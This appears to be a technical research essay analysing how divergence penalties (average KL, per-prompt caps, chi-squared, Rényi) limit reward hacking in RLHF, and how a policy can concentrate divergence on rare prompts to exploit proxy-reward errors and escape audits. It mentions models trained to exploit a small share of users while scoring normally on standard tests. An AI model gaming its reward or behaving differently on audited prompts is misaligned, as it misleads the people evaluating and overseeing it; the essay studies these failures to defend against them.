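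Best-of-n sampling can enforce a KL limit on each prompt, but it takes a lot of computation. A limit of 5 nats corresponds to generating about 400 candidates for every answer and keeping the best one. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate best-of-n, but the guarantee for each prompt then no longer applies, because the trained model uses the same weights for every prompt.

GRPO's rescaling splits the KL budget evenly across prompts during training only when the reward distribution has the same shape on every prompt. Jia and colleagues skip the rescaling because, with right-or-wrong rewards, it gives extra weight to problems where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

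A more thorough approach replaces each score with its rank, the share of the reference's responses to the same prompt that score lower. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this transformation, which spreads the scores uniformly between 0 and 1 whatever their original distribution. A shared β then gives the same KL on every prompt with many possible responses. At 2 nats, the tilt strength is about 20, and the highest-ranked response becomes about 20 times as likely as under the reference. Sampling 19 responses from the reference and picking the best has a similar effect.

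Even so, Khalaf and colleagues show that a policy can over-optimise on this scale. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Where it rises and then falls, they find the peak using a sample of responses with true scores. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a softened version of best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than the standard version.

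They chose a single prompt so that all the scores would be comparable. With many prompts, their method uses the same n for all of them, so n is too large for prompts where the proxy goes wrong early and too small for prompts where it stays accurate.

Softened best-of-n picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. The paper defines the proxy's error separately for each prompt, but its method applies one temperature to the raw scores on all prompts. As a result, it almost always picks the top candidate on prompts where scores vary widely, and picks almost at random where they vary little. Softening therefore brings back some of the uneven split of KL across prompts, though it never spends more KL on any prompt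 than best-of-n allows.

### A different penalty for each example

Some methods vary the KL penalty coefficient β from one training example to the next. In principle this can produce any of the splits above, depending on how the method sets β. With normal errors, the capped split corresponds to β = 0.50 on ordinary prompts and 3.2 on error-prone ones, and the equal-error split to 0.50 and 50.

Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Standard DPO uses one β for the whole dataset. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair according to how well the current model, used as a judge of preferences, tells the two responses apart when β changes slightly. The paper criticises an earlier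 method, β-DPO, for claiming to depend on the quality of each pair without really setting β pair by pair. *SP^2DPO* (2026) sets β for each pair before training, by analysing the pair's meaning. It argues that a single β treats a serious safety violation and a small difference in style as equally informative.

The second approach is closer to what the equal-error split requires, because the analysis could in principle identify pairs with unreliable labels. The criterion in ε-DPO measures how well the model fits the preference labels, and a model can fit a wrong label as well as a right one.

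The effect of a larger β also depends on how long training runs. The SP²DPO paper describes larger values as producing stronger updates, which can be true early on because the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β. At the optimum, the shift in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities is ln(p/(1−p))/β, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. A developer who raised β on unreliable pairs to limit their influence, but stopped training early, could increase their influence instead.

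### Heavy tails defeat a cap of any size

The capped numbers above are valid only if the gain curve is finite at the cap c. On a heavy-tailed prompt, the curve is infinite at any positive KL, so any positive cap still allows the policies that produce catastrophic Goodhart.

Even when errors have a maximum, a policy can reach a large average error within a per-prompt KL limit. Suppose the errors follow the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, but can't exceed 1,000. Under a 5-nat limit, the policy can give 24% of its responses errors above 900, for an average error of about 225. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, the limit would allow an average error of only 3.2. Getting the heavy-tailed prompt down to roughly that level would take a limit well below 0.1 nats, which would stop almost all useful learning on every other prompt.

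Best-of-n behaves very differently at the same KL. The table compares the error exploited by taking the best of 16 candidates, chosen by error alone, with the most any policy can exploit at 1.84 nats. All errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Errors | Best of 16 | Any policy at 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Exponential right tail | 2.38 | 3.29 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.80 | no limit |

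Picking the best of 16 candidates can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the reference. The average error is therefore at most 16 times the reference's average error with negative errors counted as zero, which is finite whenever the errors have a finite mean. This bound loosens as the number of candidates grows. The best of 1,000 candidates has an average error of about 8 with these heavy tails and 3.2 with normal errors. A KL limit does not cap how much more likely a response can become, so a policy can make an extreme response billions of times more likely while barely increasing its KL, as long as it still gives that response rarely.

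## Does another divergence stop the concentration?

Another divergence can stop the concentration, depending on how it combines prompts. In the running example, limiting the chi-squared divergence averaged over prompts removes most of the gain from concentration and keeps the exploited error finite for many heavy-tailed errors. Limiting the average of per-prompt Rényi divergences allows almost as much concentration as limiting KL does. Both divergences also make it harder for the policy to learn good answers that the reference rarely gives.

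### Divergences that count large ratios more heavily

Let w be the ratio between the probability of a response under the policy and its probability under the reference. Prompt KL is the average of ln w over the policy's own responses. The chi-squared divergence is the average of w itself over the same responses, minus 1. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = ln( the policy's average of w^(α−1) ) / (α − 1).

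The Rényi divergence D_α becomes KL as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ² and that D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities.

The difference matters when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier table, a policy reached an average error of 10 at a prompt KL of only 0.014 nats by putting 0.067% of its probability on responses with errors above 10,000. Those responses are about 3 billion times as likely under the policy as under the reference. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 22, but chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so the policy's chi-squared divergence is about 2 million.

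Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD* that best-of-n sampling has a Rényi divergence of at most ln n at every order. At order 2, their formula is ln(n²/(2n−1)). A chi-squared divergence of 6.4, which equals a Rényi divergence of 2 nats at order 2, therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 14 responses.

### Averaging inside or outside the logarithm

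For KL, the average over prompts equals the joint divergence of prompt and response, an equality that *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) states for any two joint distributions that share a marginal. For Rényi divergence the two numbers differ. The joint divergence is

ln( E_x exp((α−1)·D_α(x)) ) / (α − 1),

where D_α(x) is the divergence on prompt x. The average over prompts sits inside the logarithm, so prompts with large divergences dominate it. By Jensen's inequality the joint divergence is never smaller than the plain average.

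Information theorists have not settled on one definition of conditional Rényi divergence. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019), which studies bets on horse races, defines another conditional version that never exceeds the joint one. A follow-up, *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* (2020), compares three versions. These differences disappear with KL. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) notes that its own definition and the joint one both become the usual averaged KL as α goes to 1.

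In the running example, suppose the policy has an order-2 divergence of 200 nats from the reference on each error-prone prompt and matches the reference elsewhere. The average divergence is 2 nats, but the joint divergence is about 195 nats. The table shows the largest divergence possible on each error-prone prompt when a 2-nat limit applies to the average and when it applies to the joint divergence.

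| Order | Limit on the average | Limit on the joint divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 200 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 200 | 31 |
| 2 | 200 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Infinite | 200 | 2 |

When the order α is at least 2, a joint limit of κ allows a group with share p of the prompts to spend roughly κ + ln(1/p)/(α−1) nats on each prompt. Raising α therefore makes the joint limit act less like an average and more like a per-prompt cap, but it doesn't have this effect on a limit on the average of the per-prompt divergences.

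### Why averaged Rényi divergence still allows concentration

If a policy is the reference restricted to a set of responses with total probability m under the reference, its Rényi divergence from the reference is ln(1/m) nats at every order. A policy allowed 200 nats on a prompt can therefore reach the same extreme responses under Rényi divergence as under KL, provided it gives only those responses.

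With normal errors, concentrating the budget has much the same effect under order-2 divergence as under KL. A policy that uses 100 nats of order-2 divergence on each error-prone prompt and 1 on each ordinary one exploits an error of about 140 on the error-prone prompts, close to the 142 exploited by the best split under KL. Its average exploited error across all prompts is about 2.5, compared with 1.9 when every prompt gets 2 nats.

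Heavier tails make concentration much more profitable. Suppose the chance of an error above z is exp(−z^θ), with θ below 1. Then k nats are enough to give only responses with errors above k^(1/θ). A group of share p that receives the whole budget has κ/p nats per prompt, so it adds about

p · (κ/p)^(1/θ)

to the average exploited error. Because 1/θ is above 1, this grows without limit as p shrinks.

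A policy can gain by concentrating its budget even when every prompt has the same errors. Suppose θ = 1/2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Spending 2 nats of order-2 divergence on every prompt exploits an average error of at most 2.5. Spending the whole budget on an arbitrary 1% of prompts raises that average to at least 90, and spending it on 0.1% raises it to about 900. Under KL, the gain curve always bends downwards, so a policy does best by spreading its budget evenly over identical prompts. With order-2 divergence, the curve bends upwards once the divergence is large, so the policy exploits more error by spending its budget on a few prompts and ruining its responses to them.

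### What an average chi-squared limit does

Since the error averages zero under the reference, the exploited error on a prompt is the reference's average of (w − 1)·e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by σ_x times the square root of χ²_x, the chi-squared divergence on that prompt. Applying the inequality again across prompts gives

exploited error ≤ √( χ · E[σ_x²] ),

where χ is the limit on the average chi-squared divergence. This holds for any error distribution with a finite variance, including heavy-tailed ones. In the running example with χ = 6.4, it is 3.57.

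The limit also restricts how far the policy can move on a small group of prompts. A group with share p of the prompts can have an average chi-squared divergence of at most χ/p. Each prompt's KL is at most ln(1 + χ²_x), so the group's average KL is at most ln(1 + χ/p). For 1% of prompts that is about 6.5 nats, compared with 200 under an average KL limit of 2. For a group a thousand times rarer the bound is 13.4 nats, so the protection weakens slowly as the group gets rarer.

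The best policy under this limit never gives a response with an error below a threshold. Above the threshold, the ratio w rises in proportion to the error. Zhang and colleagues derive this form for a single prompt. With an average limit, the proportionality constant before rescaling is the same on every prompt. The table shows what this policy exploits at χ = 6.4, using the same error distributions as before.

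| Errors on each prompt | Average, even split | Average, best split | Worst 1%, best split | Worst 1%, best split with 2 nats of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.88 | 1.93 | 25 | 142 |
| Exponential right tail | 2.52 | 2.65 | 45 | 2,048 |
| Loophole used once in 1,000 responses | 2.76 | 3.57 | 179 | 316 |
| Heavy-tailed (three degrees of freedom) | 2.07 | 2.29 | 59 | no limit |

With normal errors, the best split is close to even, with about 3.7 nats of KL on an error-prone prompt and 1.7 on an ordinary one. The loophole is the worst case, because its error takes only two values and the policy can reach the Cauchy–Schwarz bound exactly. The policy uses the loophole in 57% of its responses to error-prone prompts.

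A chi-squared limit also reduces exploitation on the prompts that a pooled histogram misses. In the earlier example with one heavy-tailed prompt in 100,000, an average KL limit let a policy give those prompts only responses with errors above 900. Under the chi-squared limit, the policy that exploits the most error on average reaches an error of about 2.6 on those prompts. Another policy could reach a larger error there, but it would exploit less error on other prompts.

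None of this helps if the error has infinite variance. A higher Rényi order can cover some of those cases, since order α requires only a finite moment of order α/(α−1). Order 3, for example, requires only a finite moment of order 1.5.

### What it costs in true value

In the running example, a policy trained on the proxy does better under a chi-squared limit than under a KL limit. The average gain in true value is 1.19, against 1.16 for the KL split that maximises the proxy, and the exploited error is 1.43 instead of 2.30. On an error-prone prompt, the exploited error is 24 instead of 116.

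In the swapped example, where the large variation on the 1% group is in true value, the same limit cuts the average gain in true value from 2.30 to 1.43. This happens because the limit, like a per-prompt KL cap, suppresses both kinds of variation.

The loss is larger for rare correct answers. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 6.4 on that prompt can solve it about 8% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy with 2 nats of KL. Solving it every time takes a chi-squared divergence of 999, so a policy can do this on at most 0.64% of prompts under an average chi-squared limit of 6.4, compared with 29% under an average KL limit of 2 nats. The chi-squared limit seems like a poor choice for maths or coding with a reliable verifier, and a reasonable one for a learned reward model that might be giving high scores to a loophole.

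Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study the same trade-off for methods that choose among sampled responses. Their bound on the shortfall in true reward on a prompt contains a term that grows with √(1 + χ²) times the typical size of the proxy's error on that prompt. Another term subtracts the gain in proxy reward, so a policy that moves too cautiously gives up real improvements. For each prompt, their method estimates the tail of the proxy scores and uses it to pick a divergence between KL and chi-squared. They report better results than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice and preference tests, across a range of models.

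They use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense from the one here, though. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a prompt heavy-tailed when many of the reference policy's responses score near the maximum. The estimate also uses only proxy scores, so it can't distinguish a prompt with many good answers from one with many overrated ones.

Chi-squared divergence is also harder to measure than KL. For a normal tilt at 2 nats of KL, half of the policy's responses have a ratio below about 7, but the average ratio is about 55. A developer with a few responses per prompt would usually underestimate the divergence, especially on the prompts where the policy had moved furthest.

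### A theorem for each prompt, a penalty on the average

Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence as a remedy for catastrophic Goodhart. Their constrained problem limits D_α to at most ε on every prompt. Their Theorem 5.2 then bounds the gain in proxy reward on each prompt by

C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (ε + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where θ describes the tail, c depends only on θ and the order α, and C measures the scale of the reward under the reference. So a fixed limit rules out unlimited gains even for θ below 1, where KL fails.

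The theorem uses a single C for all prompts. In the running example, C would have to be large enough for the error-prone prompts, which makes it ten times as large as the ordinary prompts require. The bound is therefore the same on every prompt and doesn't show where the errors are. Its constants are also loose. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, the proof's conditions put c at about 9, so the bound is about 500C at ε = 2 and still about 340C at ε = 0, where the policy hasn't moved. Zhang and colleagues list the sharpness of the constants as an open problem.

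The guarantee comes from limiting the divergence on every prompt, like the per-prompt KL caps discussed earlier, but with a divergence that also handles heavy tails. The training objective, however, subtracts β times D_α from the reward and averages the result over prompts, using the same β for every prompt, so the policy can still concentrate its divergence on some of them. A single β matches a separate limit for each prompt only if it happens to produce the same divergence on every prompt.

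The penalty has a worse problem when the tails are heavy enough, because the penalised objective then has no maximum, even on a single prompt and at any order. Restricting the policy to errors above z adds at least z to the reward and incurs a penalty of β·z^θ. For θ below 1, the added reward eventually outgrows the penalty. A penalty on chi-squared itself, without the logarithm, avoids this problem because the gain net of the penalty is at most σ_x²/(4β) on any prompt.

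### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that had already been trained on demonstrations. A 0.5B reward model trained on human preferences supplied the proxy reward, and a larger reward model served as the true value. Ordinary reward models look light-tailed, so the researchers made the tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. If the original scores are normal, the transformed scores have θ between 1/5 and 1/3. The researchers fixed β at 1, tried orders 1 to 10, trained for up to 1,500 steps with GRPO and evaluated on 128 held-out prompts.

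Under KL with the transformed rewards, the proxy's scores kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the larger model's scores rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the larger model's scores typically rose and levelled off. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the final scores in its text, so it's hard to say how much improvement was lost by using the stronger penalty instead of stopping the KL run at its peak.

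A stronger penalty is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so at the same β a higher order gives a penalty at least as strong. Without runs at other values of β, we can't tell whether a stricter KL penalty would also have prevented the collapse. GRPO may have helped too, if the version used rescales rewards in the usual way, which limits the effect of extreme scores.

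When the test was repeated with heavy-tailed random noise added to the reward, at orders 2 to 10, scores again rose and leveled off. The description of that experiment lists no KL run for comparison.

A more realistic test used the gibberish attack described earlier. Under KL, a second reward model's scores rose and then fell as the attacked model's scores climbed. At orders 2 and 4, both models' scores rose together and then flattened. This is better evidence than the artificial transformations because the heavy upper tail came from the reward model's own weaknesses.

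However, neither setup tests concentration across prompts. In the gibberish experiment, the reward model saw only the response and not the prompt, so a given response got the same score on every prompt. The main experiment used only 16 of the 128 evaluation prompts to estimate Rényi divergence. If 1% of prompts were error-prone, a random set of 16 would contain none of them 85% of the time.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the penalties more fairly by picking the best coefficient for each type in each of five environments, then measuring median true reward over five random seeds. Chi-squared often did better than KL. Penalising changes in the whole distribution of states and actions also consistently beat penalising changes in the actions alone. When a policy responds to prompts, it can't change the prompt distribution, so the state-action distribution is the joint distribution of prompt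 and response, and its chi-squared divergence is exactly the average of the per-prompt divergences. The result supports an average chi-squared penalty as a practical default for unreliable rewards, although choosing the best coefficient required access to the true reward.

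## What can be guaranteed for the worst prompts?

An average KL limit gives a strong guarantee for the average prompt, a much weaker one for the worst 1% of prompts, and none for any single prompt. In the running example with normal errors, the average exploited error can't exceed 2.82, but the average over the worst 1% can reach 200. Only a limit on each prompt's KL bounds the error on every prompt, so only that bound still holds if users can pick prompts to trigger errors. Audits can show that concentrated KL is rare, but they can't rule it out on unsampled prompts.

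### Three guarantees

With normal errors, the exploited error on a prompt is at most σ_x√(2K_x), so the guarantee depends on what we know about K_x.

If we know only that K_x averages at most κ, the average exploited error is at most √(2κ·E[σ_x²]). Within any group A that makes up a share α of prompts, K_x can average at most κ/α nats, so the exploited error averages at most σ_A√(2κ/α), where σ_A is the root-mean-square error scale of the prompts in the group. For a given α, this bound is largest when A contains the prompts with the largest error scales. To bound the error on every prompt, we need a cap c on each K_x, which limits the error on prompt x to σ_x√(2c).

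| Guarantee for | KL limit needed | Most exploited error, normal errors | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average prompt | average κ | √(2κ·E[σ_x²]) | 2.82 |
| The worst 10% of prompts | average κ | σ_A√(2κ/α) | 20.9 |
| The worst 1% | average κ | σ_A√(2κ/α) | 200 |
| The worst 0.1% | average κ | σ_A√(2κ/α) | 632 |
| Every prompt | cap of 5 nats on each | σ_x√(2c), with the largest σ_x | 31.6 |

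A policy can reach any one of the bounds under the average limit, but not all of them at once. The policy that reaches 2.82 on average exploits an error of 142 on the worst 1% of prompts, and the policy that reaches 200 on those prompts spends no KL on ordinary ones.

The bound for the worst share of prompts grows without limit as that share shrinks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no function of the average KL can bound the largest KL. They give one context, which occurs with probability p, a KL of 1 and every other context a KL of 0. The average KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the largest stays at 1. Their contexts are points in a response where the model chooses its next token, but the same proof works for prompts.

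Other error distributions need the general formula for the gain curve. The average guarantee uses κ and the average of ψ_x over all prompts, and the worst-share guarantee uses κ/α and the average of ψ_x over the group. With exponential errors, the bound for the worst 1% is 2,053 instead of 200. With heavy-tailed errors, none of the three guarantees is finite. A chi-squared limit gives finite bounds if the errors have finite variance. The earlier bound on the average, √(χ·E[σ_x²]), becomes σ_A√(χ/α) on the worst share.

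### Why the mean error scale gives the wrong bound

A policy with an average KL of κ nats can exploit more error than E[σ_x]·√(2κ), where σ_x is the error scale on prompt x. An even split of the KL across prompts reaches exactly that value, which is 2.18 in the running example. A policy that concentrates its KL on prompts with larger σ_x reaches 2.82.

The mistake is to average the error scale and the KL separately. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two factors are uncorrelated, and a policy that concentrates its KL makes them strongly correlated. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality avoids this problem, because it bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares, whatever the correlation:

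E[σ_x·√(2K_x)] ≤ √(E[σ_x²])·√(E[2K_x]) ≤ √(2κ·E[σ_x²]).

The two sides are equal when the policy uses the whole budget with K_x proportional to σ_x², the best split from before. Applying the same inequality within a group gives the worst-share bound.

The corrected bound is also easier to use because a developer doesn't need to know the error scale of any particular prompt. If we shift the errors to average zero on each prompt, their mean square over all prompts and responses is exactly E[σ_x²]. Without the shift, the mean square is at least as large, so the bound still holds. The developer still has to assume that the errors are normal on each prompt and can't confirm this from the pooled data.

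### What average-divergence bounds promise in reinforcement learning

Some well-known guarantees in reinforcement learning use an average divergence but can be mistaken for guarantees about every state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) proves that the new policy's return, meaning its total reward over time, is at least an estimated gain minus a correction. The correction is proportional to the total variation distance between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and by Pinsker's inequality it is at most √(KL/2).

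It follows that an update with an average KL of at most δ can lower the return by at most

√(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. The constant ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. So the divergence is an average, but the constant is still a maximum over states, and one rarely visited state can make it large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee allows the return to fall by 1,400 times ε. The later bound by Li, Clavette and He also has a maximum in its constant, taken over both states and actions.

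The bound includes a maximum because the new policy might visit a rare state more often than the old one did. As with TRPO's bound, this correction disappears for prompts if we treat a whole response as one action. The update is then guaranteed not to lower the average proxy reward, but this implies nothing about the true value.

We could bound the exploited error in a similar way. If M_x is the largest absolute error on prompt x, the exploited error there is at most M_x√(2K_x). Suppose each prompt has the loophole from the earlier example, with an error of 32 on ordinary prompts and 316 on error-prone ones. At an average KL of 2 nats, using the largest M_x for every prompt gives a bound of 632, and using the root-mean-square of M_x gives 89. The best policy reaches an exploited error of 15.0.

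*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a step and proves two bounds, one using the largest token-level divergence and the other using an average. The correction in the average version is 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation distances over the response's tokens, where ξ is the largest absolute reward of any response. The paper derives this bound for a single prompt, and a single ξ for many prompts would have to cover the most extreme reward on any of them. The bound also weakens quickly as responses get longer. Over 1,000 tokens, an average distance of just over 0.0005 per token brings the sum above 0.5, which makes the correction larger than any possible change in reward.

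Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL of at most 0.0001 at any token and rewards between 0 and 1, the correction in the older bound is 1,677. Their own bounds reduce it to about 8, which is still more than the largest possible reward. All their bounds depend on the largest token-level divergence, so they drop a whole response from training if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They argue that dropping single tokens changes the training loss but not the divergence between the two policies. The same objection seems to apply to dropping whole responses, and their check covers only contexts that appear in the data.

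The gap between theory and practice remains. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still states the improvement guarantee in terms of the largest divergence over states. Jia and colleagues use the largest KL over prompts in their guarantee, then replace it with a batch average "for tractability". Both guarantees, like TRPO's limit, concern the distance between successive policies rather than the distance from the reference.

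### When the mix of prompts changes after training

So far the prompt distribution has been fixed, but users can change it even though training can't. If no prompt becomes more than w times as common as it was in training, the average KL under the new mix is at most wκ, because each prompt's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of w.

The worst change of this kind keeps only the worst 1/w of the old prompts and makes each w times as common. The guarantee for w is therefore the worst-share guarantee with α = 1/w. For example, if error-prone prompts go from 1% of use to 10%, w is 10, and the bound on the average exploited error rises from 2.82 to 20.9, the same as the bound for the worst 10% of prompts.

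The table shows what happens to three policies from the earlier sections when the mix changes like this.

| Policy | Average KL before | Average KL after | Exploited error before | Exploited error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 2 | 11.0 | 2.82 | 15.5 |
| Best split under a 5-nat cap | 2 | 2.3 | 2.28 | 4.9 |
| Even split | 2 | 2 | 2.18 | 3.8 |

A small change in overall traffic can still make w very large. Suppose a type of prompt that made up one in a million training prompts spreads online and becomes 1% of use. Then w is about 10,000, and those prompts alone could bring the average KL to 20,000 nats. With a 5-nat cap on each prompt, they could contribute at most 0.05 nats.

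If users choose prompts adversarially, they can make any prompt as common as they like, so no finite w applies. Only the per-prompt bound, σ_x√(2c), still holds. It can be weak, because σ_x must now be the largest error scale on any prompt a user could write, which may be far above 10. The cap must also hold on prompts that training never sampled. Best-of-n sampling ensures this, but a training penalty doesn't. Since exploited error measures the change from the reference policy, no KL limit protects users from bad answers that the reference already gave.

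### What research on reward shift assumes about prompts

Tang and colleagues allow the prompts used to train the reward model to differ from the prompts used to evaluate the policy. But they assume the evaluation prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so their theorems don't cover a change in the mix of prompts after the evaluation.

They bound the difference between average proxy reward and average true value by the product of two factors. The first is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data, which is the correct average for the reason given above. The second is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the prompts and responses in use and those in the training data. They then bound the second factor by another product, with one term for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy.

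The part for prompts is an average, so it can be small even when a group of prompts has little training data. It would be only 1.04 if a group made up 0.1% of the reward model's training prompts but 1% of the prompts in use. The part for the policy is a maximum over prompts. In the running example, it is 7.4 for the even split and more than 10⁴³ for the best split, although both have an average KL of 2 nats. An average KL limit therefore isn't enough to make this bound useful.

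Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, make a similar assumption in studying how much feedback training needs. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the guarantee covers average reward minus the average KL penalty. A coverage constant D limits the worst case. If two candidate reward functions differ by a root-mean-square of d on the reference policy's responses, they differ by at most D·d on any prompt and response. For a reward model linear in 4,000 features, a suitably chosen reference policy can bring D down to the order of 63, so the error on a particular prompt and response could still be dozens of times the typical error. D may be larger for the reference policy a developer actually has.

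Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prepare for changes in the prompts by training both the reward model and the policy against the worst distribution within a set total variation distance of the training distribution. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples in each batch that have the highest loss or the lowest penalised reward. Prompts that never appear in the training data get no weight.

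The two steps should affect concentration differently. Training the reward model this way could reduce its errors on the prompts where it fits worst, which are the ones a policy exploits most. Reweighting prompts doesn't change the optimal policy if the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt separately, because the same tilt is best whatever weight the prompt has. If prompts share the policy's parameters, reweighting shifts training towards prompts with low penalised reward, which are unlikely to be the ones where the policy already earns a high score from reward errors.

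Mandal and colleagues trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters that performed better on two datasets they hadn't been trained on, with the clearest gains in reasoning. These are average results on new data, so they don't show how the models did on the worst prompts. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) addresses the same concern, that common training methods can be fragile when users' prompts differ from the alignment data, by preparing for shifts in spans of tokens.

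### What an audit can show

An auditor who can run both the policy and the reference can estimate a prompt's KL from the summed log-ratio of each response, without human labels.

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 random prompts and finds none with an unusually high sum. If a share p of prompts had an excess that one response would reveal, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − p)^3000. This is 5% when p is 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. But under an average limit of 2 nats, 0.1% of prompts could still have a KL of 2/0.001 = 2,000 nats each. With normal errors of scale 10, that allows an exploited error of 632 per prompt.

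A larger audit doesn't lower that ceiling. With 30,000 clean prompts, the group's share falls below 0.01%, but the possible KL on each of its prompts rises to 20,000 nats. The larger audit does reduce the number of people affected, and it lowers the most that the group can add to the average exploited error from 0.63 to 0.2. These figures assume that the average KL limit holds, but developers also estimate that average from sampled prompts, so they can miss the same rare group.

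The design of the audit matters in several ways:

- Random prompts have to come from real use. Standard test questions may lack whatever cue sets off the behaviour, as when the models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of users scored normally on standard tests.
- If the policy exploits an error in only 36% of its responses to an affected prompt, one response per prompt reveals it 36% of the time, and the 0.1% becomes about 0.28%.
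- More prompts are usually a better use of computation than more responses to each. Tang and colleagues find that one response per prompt is best when every response costs the same. If reading a prompt costs eight times as much as writing a response, their formula gives four.

Auditors should also avoid clipped log-ratios. Developers often clip each response's log-ratio to a fixed range to reduce noise. Tang and colleagues recommend choosing the range so that it cuts off a set fraction of the most extreme values. With 10,000 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, that fraction is about 6%. In the running example, the best split of the KL budget would put every error-prone prompt in that 6%, and a prompt at 100 nats would count as about 3.4 nats. The measured average would be 1 nat instead of 2. If the training penalty used the same clipping, moving further from the reference on those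 prompts would not increase the policy's penalty.

To find out whether high KL made the answers worse, the auditor still needs trusted labels from people or from a much better judge. KL can reduce the labelling needed by showing where to look. In the running example, about 30 of 3,000 sampled prompts would stand out, and reviewers could compare the policy's and the reference's answers on those. These labels measure the error that this policy exploits but not how far the tail extends, so they can't be used to predict what further training would find.

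### Separate limits for known groups

Setting a separate average limit for each known group of prompts, such as a language or a medical specialism, is a compromise between one overall average limit and a cap on each prompt. If errors are normally distributed and group g has limit κ_g and root-mean-square error scale σ_g, the group's average exploited error is at most σ_g√(2κ_g), however common the group becomes. In the running example, a limit of 2 nats on the error-prone group lowers the bound for those prompts from 200 to 20.

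Group averages are easier to measure than individual prompts because the noise averages out over many prompts. With labels for two reference responses to each of 200 prompts in a group, the estimate of σ_g would typically be off by about 5%, if the errors are normal and the group has one error scale. Measuring error by group also helps avoid the main drawback of a uniform cap. In the swapped example, where the large variation on the 1% group is in true value, a 2-nat limit on that group would lower the average gain in true value from 2.30 to 1.60. A developer whose labels showed that the proxy was reliable there could set the limit higher.

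Each group would need its own penalty coefficient, and setting these by hand could be difficult. In one of Achiam and colleagues' robot tasks, a fixed penalty of 1 on unsafe behaviour led to very large violations, while a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward. Using a separate controller for each group would avoid setting the coefficients by hand, but each controller needs enough prompts from its group in every batch, so developers would have to sample rare groups more often than they occur.

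Auditors can use the groups as well. If 300 random prompts from a group show no excess, then fewer than about 1% of the group's prompts have one, at 95% confidence. If the group is 1% of all use, its affected prompts are less than about 0.01% of the total. An auditor sampling from all prompts would need 30,000 to establish the same bound.

A group limit is still an average over the group's prompts. If 1% of the error-prone group's prompts were much worse than the rest, a 2-nat group limit would allow 200 nats on each of them. That is a hundredth of the 20,000 nats allowed by the overall limit alone, but still enough to change the answers completely. Group limits also do little when the prompts that matter don't match any group that developers defined. Limits set by language or topic would not have stopped the chatbot that learned to treat users differently by their favourite colour.
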